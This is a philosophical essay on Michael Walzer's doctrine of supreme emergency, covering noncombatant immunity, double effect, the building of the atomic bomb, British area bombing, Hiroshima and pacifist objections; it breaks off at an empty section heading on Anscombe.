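# Supreme emergency and the moral case against building weapons of mass killing

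## The rule against killing civilians and the problem of the atomic bomb

The doctrine of supreme emergency holds that a political community facing imminent and monstrous defeat may deliberately kill enemy civilians when nothing else will prevent that defeat. The American philosopher Michael Walzer developed it in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), taking the name from Winston Churchill's phrase about the threat from Nazi Germany. Pacifists and moral absolutists reject the doctrine because they think no danger can justify such killing. Some critics also think no danger can justify designing weapons for that purpose.

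The atomic bomb raises both the question about killing and the one about designing. Some of the physicists who began work on it abhorred mass killing and understood that the bomb was suited to destroying cities. They went ahead because they feared that Hitler would get it first.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who moved to Liverpool in 1939, wrote in 1985 that the thought of using his knowledge to make such a weapon was "abhorrent to me", in a passage that opens the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled working out in February 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium could produce a huge explosion. He tried to push the idea out of his mind, since he thought weapons of mass destruction were no business of a pure scientist. But German scientists had done much of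 the work that led to the discovery of fission (the splitting of the uranium atom), and they might not share his scruples. He argued with himself all summer, and after Germany overran Poland he decided to start work. He reasoned that Britain needed the bomb so that nobody would use it, because if Hitler had one, only the threat of retaliation could hold him back. Speaking decades later, Rotblat said this argument let him still his conscience, which doesn't quite mean he thought it was a good one.

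### When to fight and how to fight

Philosophers mostly discuss such cases within just war theory, which tries to justify some wars while limiting what anyone may do in them. The theory has two parts. *Jus ad bellum* concerns whether to go to war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* gives the usual conditions: a just cause, a legitimate authority, a right intention, a reasonable prospect of success, proportionality, and war as a last resort. The traditional just causes are national defence (one's own or an ally's) and intervention to stop atrocities. *Jus in bello* concerns conduct during war. It requires soldiers to attack only military objectives, to keep unintended harm to civilians in proportion to what an attack achieves, and to choose the least harmful means that will work.

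On the traditional view, which international law follows, the two halves are independent. A soldier fighting for a good cause has no more right to kill civilians than a soldier fighting for a bad one. Philosophers known as revisionists dispute much of this. They deny, for instance, that soldiers on the unjust side act rightly by fighting within the rules. But if the traditional view is correct, the justice of the war against Hitler does not determine what the Allies were permitted to do to a German or Japanese city.

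Noncombatant immunity, the rule that protects the people in those cities, forbids deliberately attacking people who take no part in the fighting. Combatants are, roughly, members of the armed forces and anyone else who joins directly in hostilities. Everyone else is a noncombatant. Walzer bases the rule on individual rights. He argues that everyone starts out with rights to life and liberty, and that killing someone in war is permissible only if that person has surrendered or lost those rights through some act of his own. In his view, a soldier has done this by taking up arms, while a baker or a schoolchild in the same town has not.

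Immunity in this sense forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, but not every action that kills civilians. Hardly any modern war could satisfy a rule that strict. For deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend, the test is proportionality, which compares the harm to civilians with the good the attack is meant to achieve. The separate test of necessity compares the attack with its alternatives. Suppose someone is trying to kill you. Killing her in self-defence would be proportionate, but if you could stop her by knocking her out, killing her would be unnecessary and therefore wrong.

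Commanders have to apply both tests before they know what will happen, so they estimate the expected harm by weighting each possible outcome by its probability. If a raid has a one in four chance of killing 200 civilians and will otherwise kill none, the expected toll is 50 lives. The commander must weigh that toll against the expected military gain, which is smaller if the raid is likely to miss. But few non-consequentialist philosophers treat this as plain arithmetic. Many give a harm more weight when the agent intends it than when he merely foresees it.

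### Intended and foreseen deaths

That difference in weight comes from the principle of double effect. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even where causing the same harm as a means to the same good would be wrong. Philosophers usually trace it to Thomas Aquinas, who used it to defend killing in self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a version that Joseph Mangan published in 1949, with four conditions:

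- the act is good in itself, or at least indifferent;
- the agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one;
- the bad effect is not the means to the good one;
- there is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

The standard illustration compares two bomber pilots. The terror bomber attacks a residential district in order to kill its inhabitants, because their deaths will weaken the enemy's will to fight. The tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that the blast will kill people living nearby. Both raids kill the same number of civilians, and both pilots are equally certain that they will. According to the doctrine of double effect, the terror bomber acts wrongly, while the tactical bomber may be acting permissibly. If all the civilians had left the night before, the tactical bomber's raid would still have succeeded, but the terror bomber's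 would have failed because it depended on killing them.

A lack of intention to kill is never enough on its own to justify the bombing. The tactical bomber must also have a target worth the expected deaths and look for less harmful ways to hit it. Walzer adds that he must be willing to take extra risks himself, or give up some of the benefit, to kill fewer people.

It can also be hard to say where an agent's means stop and the side effects begin. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. A terror bomber might argue that he only needs the enemy government to *believe* the civilians are dead, so their actual deaths are no part of his plan. Almost everyone thinks this is a bad excuse, but no one has found a generally accepted principle that rules it out.

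Very large bombs make the whole scheme harder to apply. In August 1939, Einstein told President Roosevelt in the *Einstein-Szilard Letter* (Einstein, 1939) that a single uranium bomb, carried by boat, might destroy an entire port and some of the surrounding territory. A port can be a military target, so an attacker could say, perhaps sincerely, that he was aiming at the docks and merely foresaw the deaths in the town. He might then pass the test of intention but still fail on proportionality, because destroying the docks would not justify destroying the town. Such a weapon is indiscriminate, meaning that its expected use cannot separate soldiers from civilians.

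### How binding is the rule?

In this debate, a realist is someone who denies that morality applies once a war has begun. A realist might spare civilians out of prudence, but would not consider killing them morally wrong. Few philosophers find this position convincing.

Pacifists hold that war is never permissible. Many of them defend a weaker claim called contingent pacifism. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, describes it as accepting that violence could be justified in principle but denying that the conditions can be met in practice. Applied to war, this means that no actual war can be known to be permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in discussing pacifism that some philosophers reach this view from just war theory itself, because they take the theory's tests seriously and conclude that real wars fail them.

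Other positions in the dispute are about moral rules in general. Simple consequentialists judge acts by their results, so they have to approve of bombing a city if it would save more lives than it takes and nothing else would do as well. Indirect consequentialists judge rules or institutions by their results instead, and they can defend a strict ban on attacking civilians by arguing that the world goes better in the long run with the ban than without it.

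Deontologists, the traditional opponents of consequentialists, hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the better outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) traces their name to the Greek word for duty. Absolutism, the strictest form of deontology, holds that deliberately killing the innocent is wrong whatever the consequences of refusing. The most common objection, as Cook (2017) puts it, is that absolutism allows a moral catastrophe whenever breaking a rule is the only way to prevent it. Some absolutists accept this.

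Threshold deontologists think a prohibition may not be broken for ordinary gains in welfare but may be broken to avert a large enough harm. On this view, killing one innocent person to save two would be wrong, but killing one to save a million might not be. Cook prefers to call this position "moderate deontology". The supreme emergency doctrine is similar because it allows noncombatant immunity to be overridden only above a very high threshold, which Walzer defines by how close the danger is and what kind it is.

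An absolutist need not be a pacifist, because absolutism rules out a type of act, and a war can in principle be fought without it. The usual example is Elizabeth Anscombe, a British philosopher who thought that deliberately killing the innocent was always wrong. As Dumitrescu (2019) explains in *Double Effect, Pacifism and Intentions*, Anscombe's use of double effect seems to permit bombing a munitions factory even though innocent civilians die in the raid. Dumitrescu doubts that her argument succeeds, but it is clearly not a pacifist's argument. A contingent pacifist may also reject absolutism, opposing every actual war without believing that any type of act is wrong in all circumstances.

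A person can be revolted by a weapon without being a pacifist or an absolutist. Rotblat wrote in *Rotblat Account* that he was not "an absolute pacifist" and could not guarantee that he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

### Using, threatening and making

Dropping an atomic bomb on a city, threatening to drop it and building it are separate acts, though arguments about the bomb often treat them as one. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Britain, distinguished them very early. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) explained to the British government how a "super-bomb" might work. They estimated that it would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite and would probably destroy life across the centre of a big city. For days afterwards, radiation would kill people who entered the area, and the wind might carry lethal contamination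 several miles.

Frisch and Peierls wrote that the bomb could probably not be used without killing large numbers of civilians, and that this "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". They considered setting it off underwater near a naval base, but thought that even against this military target, flooding and radiation would probably kill many civilians. However, they argued that no shelter would protect people on a large scale, so if Germany had the bomb, the most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar one. They therefore thought Britain should start making the bomb as soon as possible, even if it had no intention of attacking with it.

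Each of these acts raises its own moral question. Using the bomb kills people, so noncombatant immunity and double effect apply directly. A threat that works kills nobody, but a sincere threat involves a conditional intention, which is a settled intention to do something if a stated event occurs, such as destroying the enemy's cities if he attacks first. If destroying cities is wrong, it is at least unclear how a government could innocently intend to do it, even on a condition it hopes will never be met. A bluff avoids this intention, but it is hard to see how a government could keep one up when its own bomber crews would have to believe the threat.

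Making the weapon is further removed from the killing. A physicist who builds a bomb may intend no attack and make no threat. Other people will decide what to do with the bomb, perhaps years later and for reasons he would reject.

A person can therefore give different answers to the three questions. In 1939 Rotblat thought, roughly, that building the bomb and threatening to retaliate with it could be right because doing so would prevent its use. Someone stricter could reply that if using the bomb is always wrong, then so is threatening to use it, and so is supplying the means to do either. Walzer's doctrine, as stated, concerns only the deliberate killing of civilians, so applying it to building a weapon takes a further argument. Timing complicates that argument because, as Frisch and Peierls pointed out, it would be too late to start production once Germany was known to have the bomb. Anyone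 who wanted a counter-threat ready in time had to begin while the danger was still uncertain.

In outline, the bomb's history ran as follows.

- August 1939: Einstein wrote to Roosevelt about the possibility of uranium bombs. He did not claim that Germany was building one, but he reported that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines.
- March 1940: Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum for the British government.
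- 1942: Roosevelt approved production of the bomb, and the US Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District to develop and build it, according to the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*.
- Late November 1944: an Allied intelligence mission found strong evidence in Strasbourg that the German programme had not got beyond research and development, as the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission* recounts.
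- August 1945: the United States dropped one bomb on Hiroshima and, three days later, another on Nagasaki. The City of Hiroshima puts the deaths there at roughly 140,000 by the end of that year. Most of the victims in both cities were civilians, according to the Atomic Archive's *How Many Were killed?*.

Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first test explosion, so the Allies did not have a working bomb in time to make the counter-threat to Hitler that Rotblat, Frisch and Peierls had in mind.

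## What counts as a supreme emergency

In his chapter on supreme emergency, Walzer mainly tries to decide whether Britain was right to begin bombing German cities in late 1940. He is wary of the concept, writing that "emergency" and "crisis" are "cant words" that people use to prepare themselves for brutality. Every war is an emergency to those fighting it, so he needs a test that excludes ordinary wartime desperation.

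His test requires that the danger be both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". A terrible danger that is still far off leaves time for other responses, and an imminent defeat may threaten nothing worse than the loss of a province.

### How bad the danger must be

People at war seldom agree on how serious a danger is, and Walzer thinks they therefore tend to judge it by how close it is. He cites the British politician Stanley Baldwin, who wrote in 1932 that no ban on bombing would survive a war, because a man with his back to the wall will use any weapon he has. Walzer replies that people in mortal danger do not always turn on the innocent, and that other people often think those in danger have a duty to accept the risk instead, or even to die. A losing country is also rarely in the position of a man about to be killed. A country with its back to the wall might lose some territory,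 pay an indemnity, lose its independence or see millions of its people killed, and these are very different dangers.

Walzer uses Nazism as his standard for the worst threats. He calls it "an ultimate threat to everything decent in our lives" and thinks the consequences of its victory would have been beyond calculation. Because he thinks the record of Nazi rule is enough to support this judgement, he does not argue for it.

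It is harder to apply that standard to anyone else. Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, reports an objection by the philosopher Stephen Nathanson, who finds two standards in Walzer. The first, a threat to civilised values, is broad and emotional. Nathanson thinks almost any frightened people could claim to face such a threat. Many Americans felt that way after the attacks of September 11, and supporters of the attackers probably felt the same about the United States. Walzer also ranks Japan's wartime atrocities below the threshold, although they too were systematic and enormous. The second standard, the extermination or enslavement of a nation, is much clearer. But Nathanson denies that Britain faced either fate in 1940, so Walzer's main example would not meet it.

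Primoratz keeps the clearer standard and tightens it. He counts four different thresholds in Walzer's writings, from a threat to "morality itself" down to a threat to one community's survival and freedom. He can't make sense of the highest, since even prisoners and guards in the Nazi and Soviet camps still made moral decisions. The lowest is ambiguous. If it means only that a state would lose its political independence, it can't justify killing civilians on a large scale. Primoratz also drops enslavement, because enslaved people, unlike the dead, can hope for freedom, and he adds ethnic cleansing, because a people driven from its land loses most of what made it a people. That leaves two "moral disasters", the extermination of a people and its expulsion from its homeland. He does not think the danger to Britain justified the bombing of German cities, and concludes that Walzer chose a bad example.

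Nathanson's point about Britain seems to depend on counting only the danger to the British. Walzer agrees with Churchill that a German victory would have been fatal to the independence of every small country in Europe, and Primoratz himself says the Nazis would have exterminated some peoples and more or less enslaved others. If those peoples count, the danger was extreme enough to meet almost any definition of a supreme emergency. This doesn't settle whether bombing German cities would have protected them.

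### Whose survival counts

Walzer next imagines that the Nazis had threatened only Britain. He thinks its leaders could still justifiably override the rights of innocent foreigners, "though not without hesitation and worry". He argues that leaders may sacrifice themselves, but not their countrymen, to uphold the moral law.

Walzer hesitates because a nation would have a permission that none of its members has. Someone facing murder may kill his attacker, but he may not kill a bystander to save himself. Walzer admits that he isn't sure he can explain this difference without giving communities a kind of transcendence he doesn't believe they have. He considers an explanation by numbers, on which a nation may violate the rights of a few to save many, but this would give large nations greater rights than small ones, which he doubts. He settles on the thought that people can live in a world where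 individuals are sometimes murdered, but that a world where whole peoples are enslaved or massacred would be unbearable. In a later essay, "Emergency Ethics", he adds that a community joins its living members to their ancestors and descendants, and that it stands to lose its "ongoingness".

Benbaji (2010), in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, sets out a challenge to this from Daniel Statman. In Statman's case, a large aggressive state is about to exterminate a small decent one, which can save itself only with weapons of mass destruction that would kill more innocent people than they saved. Walzer's reasoning seems to permit their use. If so, the permission can't rest on choosing the lesser harm, at least if harm means the number of innocent people killed.

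Statman therefore tries treating the exemption as a form of self-defence, where numbers mostly don't matter, since a victim may kill ten guilty attackers to save her own life. This fails as well, because most people in the aggressor's cities are not attackers. A German street cleaner bore no real responsibility for the threat to Britain, and a German child bore none at all. Statman concludes that the exemption has no moral basis.

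Benbaji tries to defend it by comparing the harms differently. Some killers believe that their victims have no moral worth and that killing them does good. Benbaji argues that such murders are worse than other unjust killings, so destroying the small state might be worse than killing two million innocent members of the large one. His argument explains why the number of deaths might not settle the matter. But a child killed by the small state's bombs loses as much as one murdered by the aggressor, and it is hard to see how the bomber's more respectful attitude could make up for so many extra deaths.

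*‘Supreme Emergencies’, ontological holism, and rights to communal membership* defends Walzer in another way, arguing that he values political communities only because of their importance to the individuals in them. If this reading is right, he doesn't rank the community above its members. But he still has to explain why the members' interest in keeping their community should outweigh the lives of people outside it.

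One way to avoid the problem is to set a higher threshold. Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, asks whether the doctrine should concern the extinction of a society or of a whole civilisation. Requiring a threat to a whole civilisation would make the exemption much rarer and less self-interested. It would also deny the exemption to a small people facing genocide alone, the case where many would most want to grant it.

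### How close the danger must be

Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, finds two requirements in Walzer's idea of imminence. The danger must be present and real, and so near that leaders have no alternative. The situation Churchill originally called a supreme emergency did not meet that standard.

Churchill used the phrase "supreme emergency" while he ran the navy as First Lord of the Admiralty, during the quiet months before Germany attacked in the west. He wanted to mine the waters of neutral Norway to cut off the Swedish iron ore that reached Germany along the Norwegian coast. The navy laid the mines on April 8, 1940, and Germany invaded Norway the next day. Walzer thinks one may do whatever is really necessary to defeat Nazism, even at the expense of innocent neutrals, but that the mining was not necessary and the British overrode Norway's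 rights "at the first minute rather than the last". They were still confident in their navy and hoping for a quick victory, and they seem to have greatly overestimated how much the loss of ore would hurt Germany.

Walzer dates the real emergency from the defeat of France in the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942, when Hitler's armies were winning everywhere. Even in those two years, he says, the danger alone did not justify otherwise forbidden acts so long as Britain had other means of fighting and winning. He later stretches the idea by calling the nuclear standoff a permanent supreme emergency.

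### The wager

To judge the bombing, Walzer imagines himself in power in 1940 and supposes that the chance of eventually defeating Germany will fall drastically unless he bombs cities. He concludes that he should "wager this determinate crime", the killing of innocent people, against the "immeasurable evil" of a Nazi triumph, but only under several conditions. There must be no other way that has even a reasonable chance of avoiding the evil. He must study the case as closely as he can, take the best advice available and look for alternatives. His sense of the danger must not be hysterical or self-serving.

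A leader can meet all these conditions and still be wrong. If Britain bombs the cities and wins, it may have been able to win without the bombing, which would make the crime unnecessary. Walzer accepts this and says that a leader who makes such a wager takes on a burden of guilt.

Walzer won't put figures on the probabilities, but the wager is easier to understand with some. Let *p* be the chance of a Nazi victory without the bombing and *q* the chance with it. Let *H* be the harm of a Nazi victory and *D* the harm the bombing does. A simple calculation favours bombing when (*p* − *q*) × *H* is greater than *D*. If bombing cuts the chance of a Nazi victory from 60 per cent to 30 per cent, the case for it is strong. But if *H* is literally immeasurable, the calculation also favours bombing that cuts the chance from 60 per cent to 59.9 per cent, and almost any other atrocity that helps a little.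 Walzer avoids this result by supposing that the bombing makes a very large difference. His argument depends heavily on this condition, but he never says how large the difference has to be.

Bellamy objects that nobody can know until afterwards whether bombing will save the country, so the doctrine gives leaders no guidance when they need it. That seems too strong, because commanders weighing an ordinary raid also have to estimate what it will achieve. But a leader who proposes to deliberately kill large numbers of civilians ought to have better evidence than usual, and Britain's leaders in 1940 had rather little.

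Walzer also rejects the reasoning of people who found the wager easier to accept because the victims were German and some were Nazis. He asks them to imagine that defeating Hitler had required deliberately killing French civilians. Most would have found that much harder to defend, even though French and German civilians had the same right not to be killed.

### The bombing of German cities

In June 1940 a directive still required British bomber crews to identify their targets and forbade indiscriminate bombing. In November, after the German raid on Coventry, Bomber Command told them simply to aim at the centre of a city. By early 1942 the aiming points had to be built-up areas, not dockyards or aircraft factories. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, recommended concentrating on working-class housing, and thought the raids could make a third of the German population homeless by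 1943. The declared purpose of the raids was to destroy civilian morale.

British bomber crews could not have hit much other than cities. They could fly effectively only at night, and their navigation was poor. A 1941 study found that about two-thirds of the aircraft sent out attacked their target, and that only a third of those, or roughly two in nine of all the aircraft sent, dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point. Walzer concludes that a planner with these figures couldn't honestly claim to be aiming at a factory and merely foreseeing the damage around it, because he could foresee that the factory would probably survive. So double effect could not excuse the raids, and the government had to choose between bombing cities and giving up strategic bombing.

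Giving up the bombing of cities would have meant giving up Britain's only offensive weapon against Germany. Arthur Harris, who ran Bomber Command from early 1942, said it was the only force in the West that could hurt the enemy. Churchill had gone further in September 1940, saying the bombers alone provided "the means of victory". Walzer thinks nobody was entitled to that much certainty. But he believes if the choice really was between bombing cities and a much greater chance of Nazi victory, bombing was justified while the emergency lasted.

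By Walzer's figures, the British policy killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and seriously injured another 780,000. Parks (1990), in *Air War and the Law of War*, cites a higher total from an official West German publication of 1958, 500,000 civilians dead through hostile action, but notes that bombing didn't cause all of these deaths. Russian artillery, for example, devastated Berlin.

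Most of the killing by Allied bombing came after the emergency, as Walzer defines it, had ended. In July 1942 Churchill observed that the Russians' fighting and America's entry into the war had opened other ways to win. He still wanted to bomb Germany on an ever-increasing scale, and the raids went on until the spring of 1945, when the Allies destroyed Dresden with the war practically won. By then defenders of the raids argued that bombing would end the war sooner and save lives overall. Walzer rejects that argument even if bombing would have done both, because winning sooner or with fewer deaths isn't the same as avoiding a monstrous defeat. He thinks most of the German civilians killed in the terror bombing died for no moral reason, and probably for no military reason either.

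Walzer's defence of the early raids also has a timing problem. In 1940 and 1941, when Britain's need was greatest, its bomber crews could barely find a city. Even Cherwell, in an optimistic forecast, expected results only by 1943, after the date at which Walzer says the emergency had passed. A leader in early 1942 couldn't have known when it would pass, so the wager may still have been reasonable, but the timing makes it doubtful that bombing cities could have countered the danger that was supposed to justify it.

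Bellamy argues that Britain faced an all-or-nothing choice in 1940 mostly because the RAF had spent twenty years preparing for one. Hugh Trenchard, the first head of the RAF, had wanted since the First World War to attack the enemy's industry and population and leave its army to the British army. Another officer, John Slessor, argued in lectures in the early 1930s for using aircraft against supply lines, communications and headquarters, which the American air force later did to great effect before the Normandy landings. Bellamy thinks the government would have had more options if Slessor had been in charge. He adds that bombing cities does little to stop an army. The danger of 1940 ended because the Luftwaffe failed to win control of the air over Britain. German production more than tripled between February 1942 and July 1944.

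A defender of Walzer can reply that Churchill had to fight with the air force he had. Earlier mistakes may leave a leader with a forced choice, even if the people who made them are to blame. But Walzer himself says that Britain could have postponed its offensive until a better time, that the rules of war would have required it to, and that some in the military were pressing for this. Harris had to resist repeated calls to use his bombers to support ground forces. If waiting was a real option, Britain did not clearly meet the condition that there be no other way.

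Bellamy himself proposes keeping the ban on targeting civilians and relaxing the other limits. In a supreme emergency, pilots could fly higher for their own safety and drop more bombs on each military target, and soldiers could take fewer precautions. He would accept almost any amount of unintended killing if the targets were important enough. He thinks this would probably kill fewer people than bombing cities on purpose, though he grants he can't prove it. But his distinction would hardly have mattered with the bombers of 1941, because a rule requiring crews to aim at a factory protects almost no one if most of the bombs land miles away.

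### What British leaders said at the time

Throughout the war, British leaders publicly maintained that the destruction of German cities was a by-product of attacks on industry, largely because they believed that the British and American publics would not support a campaign against civilians. Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, argued that an entire industrial city was a military target. In February 1944 a minister assured the House of Lords that the RAF had never carried out pure terror raids. Walzer, by contrast, writes as though Churchill's government had recognised that bombing civilians was a crime and decided to do it because of the danger Britain faced.

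The public believed them, or wanted to. As late as 1944, opinion surveys found that an overwhelming majority of Britons thought the raids were directed only at military targets. They may not have objected to the truth. In a 1941 poll, about three-quarters of people in some rural northern areas, which had hardly been bombed, wanted reprisal raids on Germany, compared with 45 per cent in central London. The campaign against terror bombing never attracted much support.

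None of this refutes Walzer's moral argument. An act can be justified even if the people who did it gave a false account of it, and a government might hide its reasons because it was desperate. But the secrecy makes his example much less useful as a model. Walzer wants leaders who are forced to bomb cities to acknowledge that they are killing the innocent, and these leaders denied it. Churchill spoke openly of the danger to Britain, but the government never admitted that it was aiming at civilians, so it never had to use that danger to justify doing so or say when the danger had passed. The denial made the policy easier to continue after 1942.

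### Rawls's version

The political philosopher John Rawls accepted a similar exemption, which he called "extreme crisis". In *50 Years After Hiroshima* (Rawls, 1995), he wrote that a democratic society must respect the rights of enemy civilians, who in a dictatorship are not responsible for starting the war, and may attack them directly only in such a crisis. He thought Britain could properly have bombed Hamburg and Berlin while it stood alone against a stronger Germany, a period that lasted at least until Russia beat off the first German assault in the summer and autumn of 1941. He allowed that the period could be extended to the summer of 1942, but not past the battle of Stalingrad, which the Germans lost early in 1943. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he wrote that it lasted until the end of 1941 or 1942.

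Rawls argued that Germany could not be allowed to win because of the place of constitutional democracy in European culture and the peculiar evil of Nazism. He thought a democratic people might do better to accept defeat if the enemy offered moderate terms and a decent political relationship afterwards, but Hitler offered only terror and force.

Rawls said he was following Walzer, and the two agree about Britain, but they may disagree about other countries. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls invoked the exemption on behalf of all "well-ordered" societies, roughly those that are not aggressive and respect human rights. He never said that a threat to one nation's survival would be enough, and his reasons suggest that it might not be. So a small country facing destruction while other decent societies were safe could plead supreme emergency under Walzer's version but perhaps not under Rawls's.

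Rawls also denied that the exemption involves balancing interests. He wrote that one has to judge whether certain objective circumstances exist, and he admitted that the concept is somewhat vague. In the 1995 essay he didn't discuss whether bombing Hamburg or Berlin would have done any good, which makes his version less demanding than Walzer's on a point where Walzer's example is already weak. Medina (2024) asks whether an exemption based on consequences fits with the rest of Rawls's broadly Kantian philosophy.

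### Why Hiroshima fails the test

Both philosophers use the exemption to condemn the atomic bombing of Japan. Walzer first makes the strongest case he can for the bombing. Japan had lost the war but was not ready to surrender unconditionally, and it had more than two million soldiers to defend the home islands. On Okinawa, nearly the whole Japanese garrison of 120,000 had died, and the Americans had suffered almost 80,000 casualties. Truman's advisers thought an invasion might cause a million more. Meanwhile, the Americans would have kept firebombing Japanese cities, and a single raid on Tokyo in March 1945 had killed an estimated 100,000 people. Two atomic bombs might look like the lesser evil by comparison.

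Walzer's answer depends on who was threatening whom. In 1940 the British argued that if they did not bomb cities, Germany would win and enslave or slaughter its opponents. By 1945 the Americans were arguing that if they did not use the atomic bomb, they themselves would kill more people by other means. James Byrnes, Truman's Secretary of State, defended the atomic bombs by saying that they had killed fewer people than continued firebombing would have. But the United States could have stopped firebombing. And an invasion was necessary only because the Americans insisted on unconditional surrender, a demand Walzer thinks they should have given up if the alternative was killing so many people. He says they owed the Japanese "an experiment in negotiation", and he calls using the bomb without one a double crime.

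This depends partly on his view that Japan's rulers were pursuing a more ordinary kind of conquest than Hitler's, so it was enough to defeat them without overthrowing them. Nathanson's point about Japanese atrocities counts against that view. People in China were also still dying in a war that Japan had started, and an American decision to stop bombing would not have saved them. But even on a much harsher view of Japan's government, the United States did not face a supreme emergency in August 1945, because Japan was in no position to win.

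Rawls reached the same verdict more directly, holding that the United States never faced an extreme crisis in its war with Japan. He believed that an invasion had become unnecessary, but said his conclusion did not depend on this. Without such a crisis, he argued, the bombings were great evils however many soldiers' lives they saved.

### Who may plead it

If a supreme emergency can permit a government to bomb civilians, it is hard to see why it could never permit anyone else to. In *Just and Unjust Wars* and a later essay, Walzer condemned terrorism by non-state groups without exception. He argued that such groups have peaceful alternatives in a democracy and that terrorism can't succeed against a totalitarian state. But the one campaign of killing civilians that he defended, the British raids before 1942, was aimed at a totalitarian state. Nathanson (2010), in *The supreme emergency exception*,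 points out that these raids fit Walzer's own definition of terrorism, the random killing of civilians for a political goal. Walzer himself calls the raids terror bombing.

C. A. J. Coady, whose argument Primoratz discusses, accuses Walzer of favouring states. Some insurgents can reasonably claim to act for a political community, and Coady asks why they should not have the same exemption. He then asks why it should not extend to a huge corporation that supports thousands of families, or to a desperate individual. Coady would rather abolish the exemption than extend it to all of them. It is persuasive largely because it is so rare, and he thinks that extending it consistently would make it common.

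In *Terrorism, Supreme Emergency and Killing the Innocent*, Schwenkenbecher (2009) accepts the extension and argues that a supreme emergency can justify terrorism even against innocent people. Walzer moved some way in this direction when he reprinted his essay on terrorism in 2004. He added that a non-state group might be justified if it faced genocide, though he thought no recent terrorists had been in that position.

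Primoratz proposes granting the exemption to peoples, whether or not they have a state. This seems the most consistent position for Walzer. If the destruction of a people matters because a people gives its members a language, a history and a way of life, then a stateless people has as much to lose as an established state. A corporation does not provide these things, so Walzer can reject Coady's step from insurgents to companies.

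Waldron considers whether the plea of supreme emergency should be neutral, so that an enemy could use it too. Walzer's two tests concern what defeat would bring, not who started the war, so an aggressor would seem to pass both if its enemies meant to massacre its people after defeating it. But his condition that there be no other means rules out most such cases, because an aggressor can usually avoid disaster by withdrawing or making peace. If it refuses, it is in roughly the position of the Americans in 1945, facing a choice that its own war aims have created. The hard case is an aggressor that has tried to surrender but whose enemies won't let it. Its civilians are as innocent as anyone else's, and it isn't obvious that they should lose a permission that other peoples have because of their government's earlier crimes.

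### How easily leaders persuade themselves

Leaders who kill civilians usually say they had to. Bellamy notes that Serb and Hutu perpetrators in Bosnia and Rwanda claimed to be protecting their own nations' security. He argues that Serbs in the 1990s could have pleaded supreme emergency sincerely, since many of them believed defeat would lead to massacre and expulsion. He doesn't find the argument plausible, but he thinks Walzer's doctrine allows people to make it.

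Primoratz replies that people can misapply any moral rule. That is true, but mistakes about this one can do unusually great harm, and they are most likely when leaders are frightened and angry. Churchill had already used the phrase to support the Norwegian plan, when the danger did not warrant it, and he kept bombing cities after naming the reason to stop. If this happened in the doctrine's best example, it is reasonable to expect other leaders to do no better. In *Area Bombing in World War II*, Lammers (1983) argues that Walzer neglects the moral difficulty of a politician who starts an immoral practice to defeat an evil regime when that practice then becomes part of common life. Walzer himself calls the British bombing the crucial precedent for the firebombing of Tokyo and then for Hiroshima.

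The exemption may spread through habit, but also because the reasoning behind it seems to extend to lesser emergencies. Daniel Statman calls this the continuum problem in *Supreme Emergencies and the Continuum Problem* (2012). Emergencies vary in severity, so if a people may kill thousands of civilians to save itself from wholesale massacre, a somewhat smaller danger would seem to permit somewhat less killing, and so on down to ordinary war, where noncombatant immunity would mean very little. Statman thinks the most promising answer is to treat the rules of war as a kind of agreement between the parties, but he isn't sure it works.

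Other critics accuse Walzer of contradicting himself. He bases the immunity of civilians on individual rights and attacks utilitarian accounts of war, but then lets consequences override those rights when the danger is great enough. Bellamy thinks this makes the rights conditional and brings Walzer close to the realists he rejects. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends him against both charges and on terrorism. Lund finds the doctrine morally troubling but tightly limited. In Lund's view, it is consistent with Walzer's belief that morality has more than one source, the value he places on political community, and his doubts about whether abstract philosophy can settle urgent political questions. Primoratz argues more simply, in Walzer's favour, that one can reject utilitarianism and still think consequences sometimes matter.

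Lund's reply works better against the charge of inconsistency than against the fear of abuse. Even if a doctrine has strict limits, the only people in a position to apply them may be the ones who want to bomb. The law gives them no such discretion. Bellamy points out that the Geneva Conventions protect people taking no part in hostilities "in all circumstances", and that a leader who orders direct attacks on them may face charges at the International Criminal Court. Waldron reads Walzer as thinking aloud about what happens, and what ought to happen, when the stakes are so high that the ordinary restraints on war are no longer viable, rather than as proposing an amendment to the laws of war.

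## Pacifist and absolutist arguments that no emergency is enough

Critics such as Bellamy and Primoratz dispute when Walzer's exemption applies and what it permits. Absolutists and pacifists think there should be no exemption. In their view, a leader in 1940 who met all of Walzer's conditions would still have had no right to bomb a city to kill its inhabitants.

Elizabeth Anscombe took this position near the start of the war, while she was a student at Oxford. She and a classmate, Norman Daniel, wrote a pamphlet, *The Justice of the Present War Examined*. They had no doubt that Britain was fighting "evil things", but denied that an enemy's hateful deeds are enough to make a war just (passage reprinted in The Catholic Thing's *just war*, 2010).

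Deng (2025), in *Elizabeth Anscombe on Just War, Legitimate Killing, and Double Effect*, lists Anscombe's seven conditions for a just war and reports that she thought Britain met four of them. Germany had attacked Poland, a lawful government had declared war, peaceful means might well have failed, and there was a reasonable hope of victory. She objected mainly to the means, because the government would not promise to spare German civilians if Germany bombed British ones first. She also wrote that if Britain's only alternative to sin was total destruction, "we must choose to be destroyed".

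### Anscombe's argument

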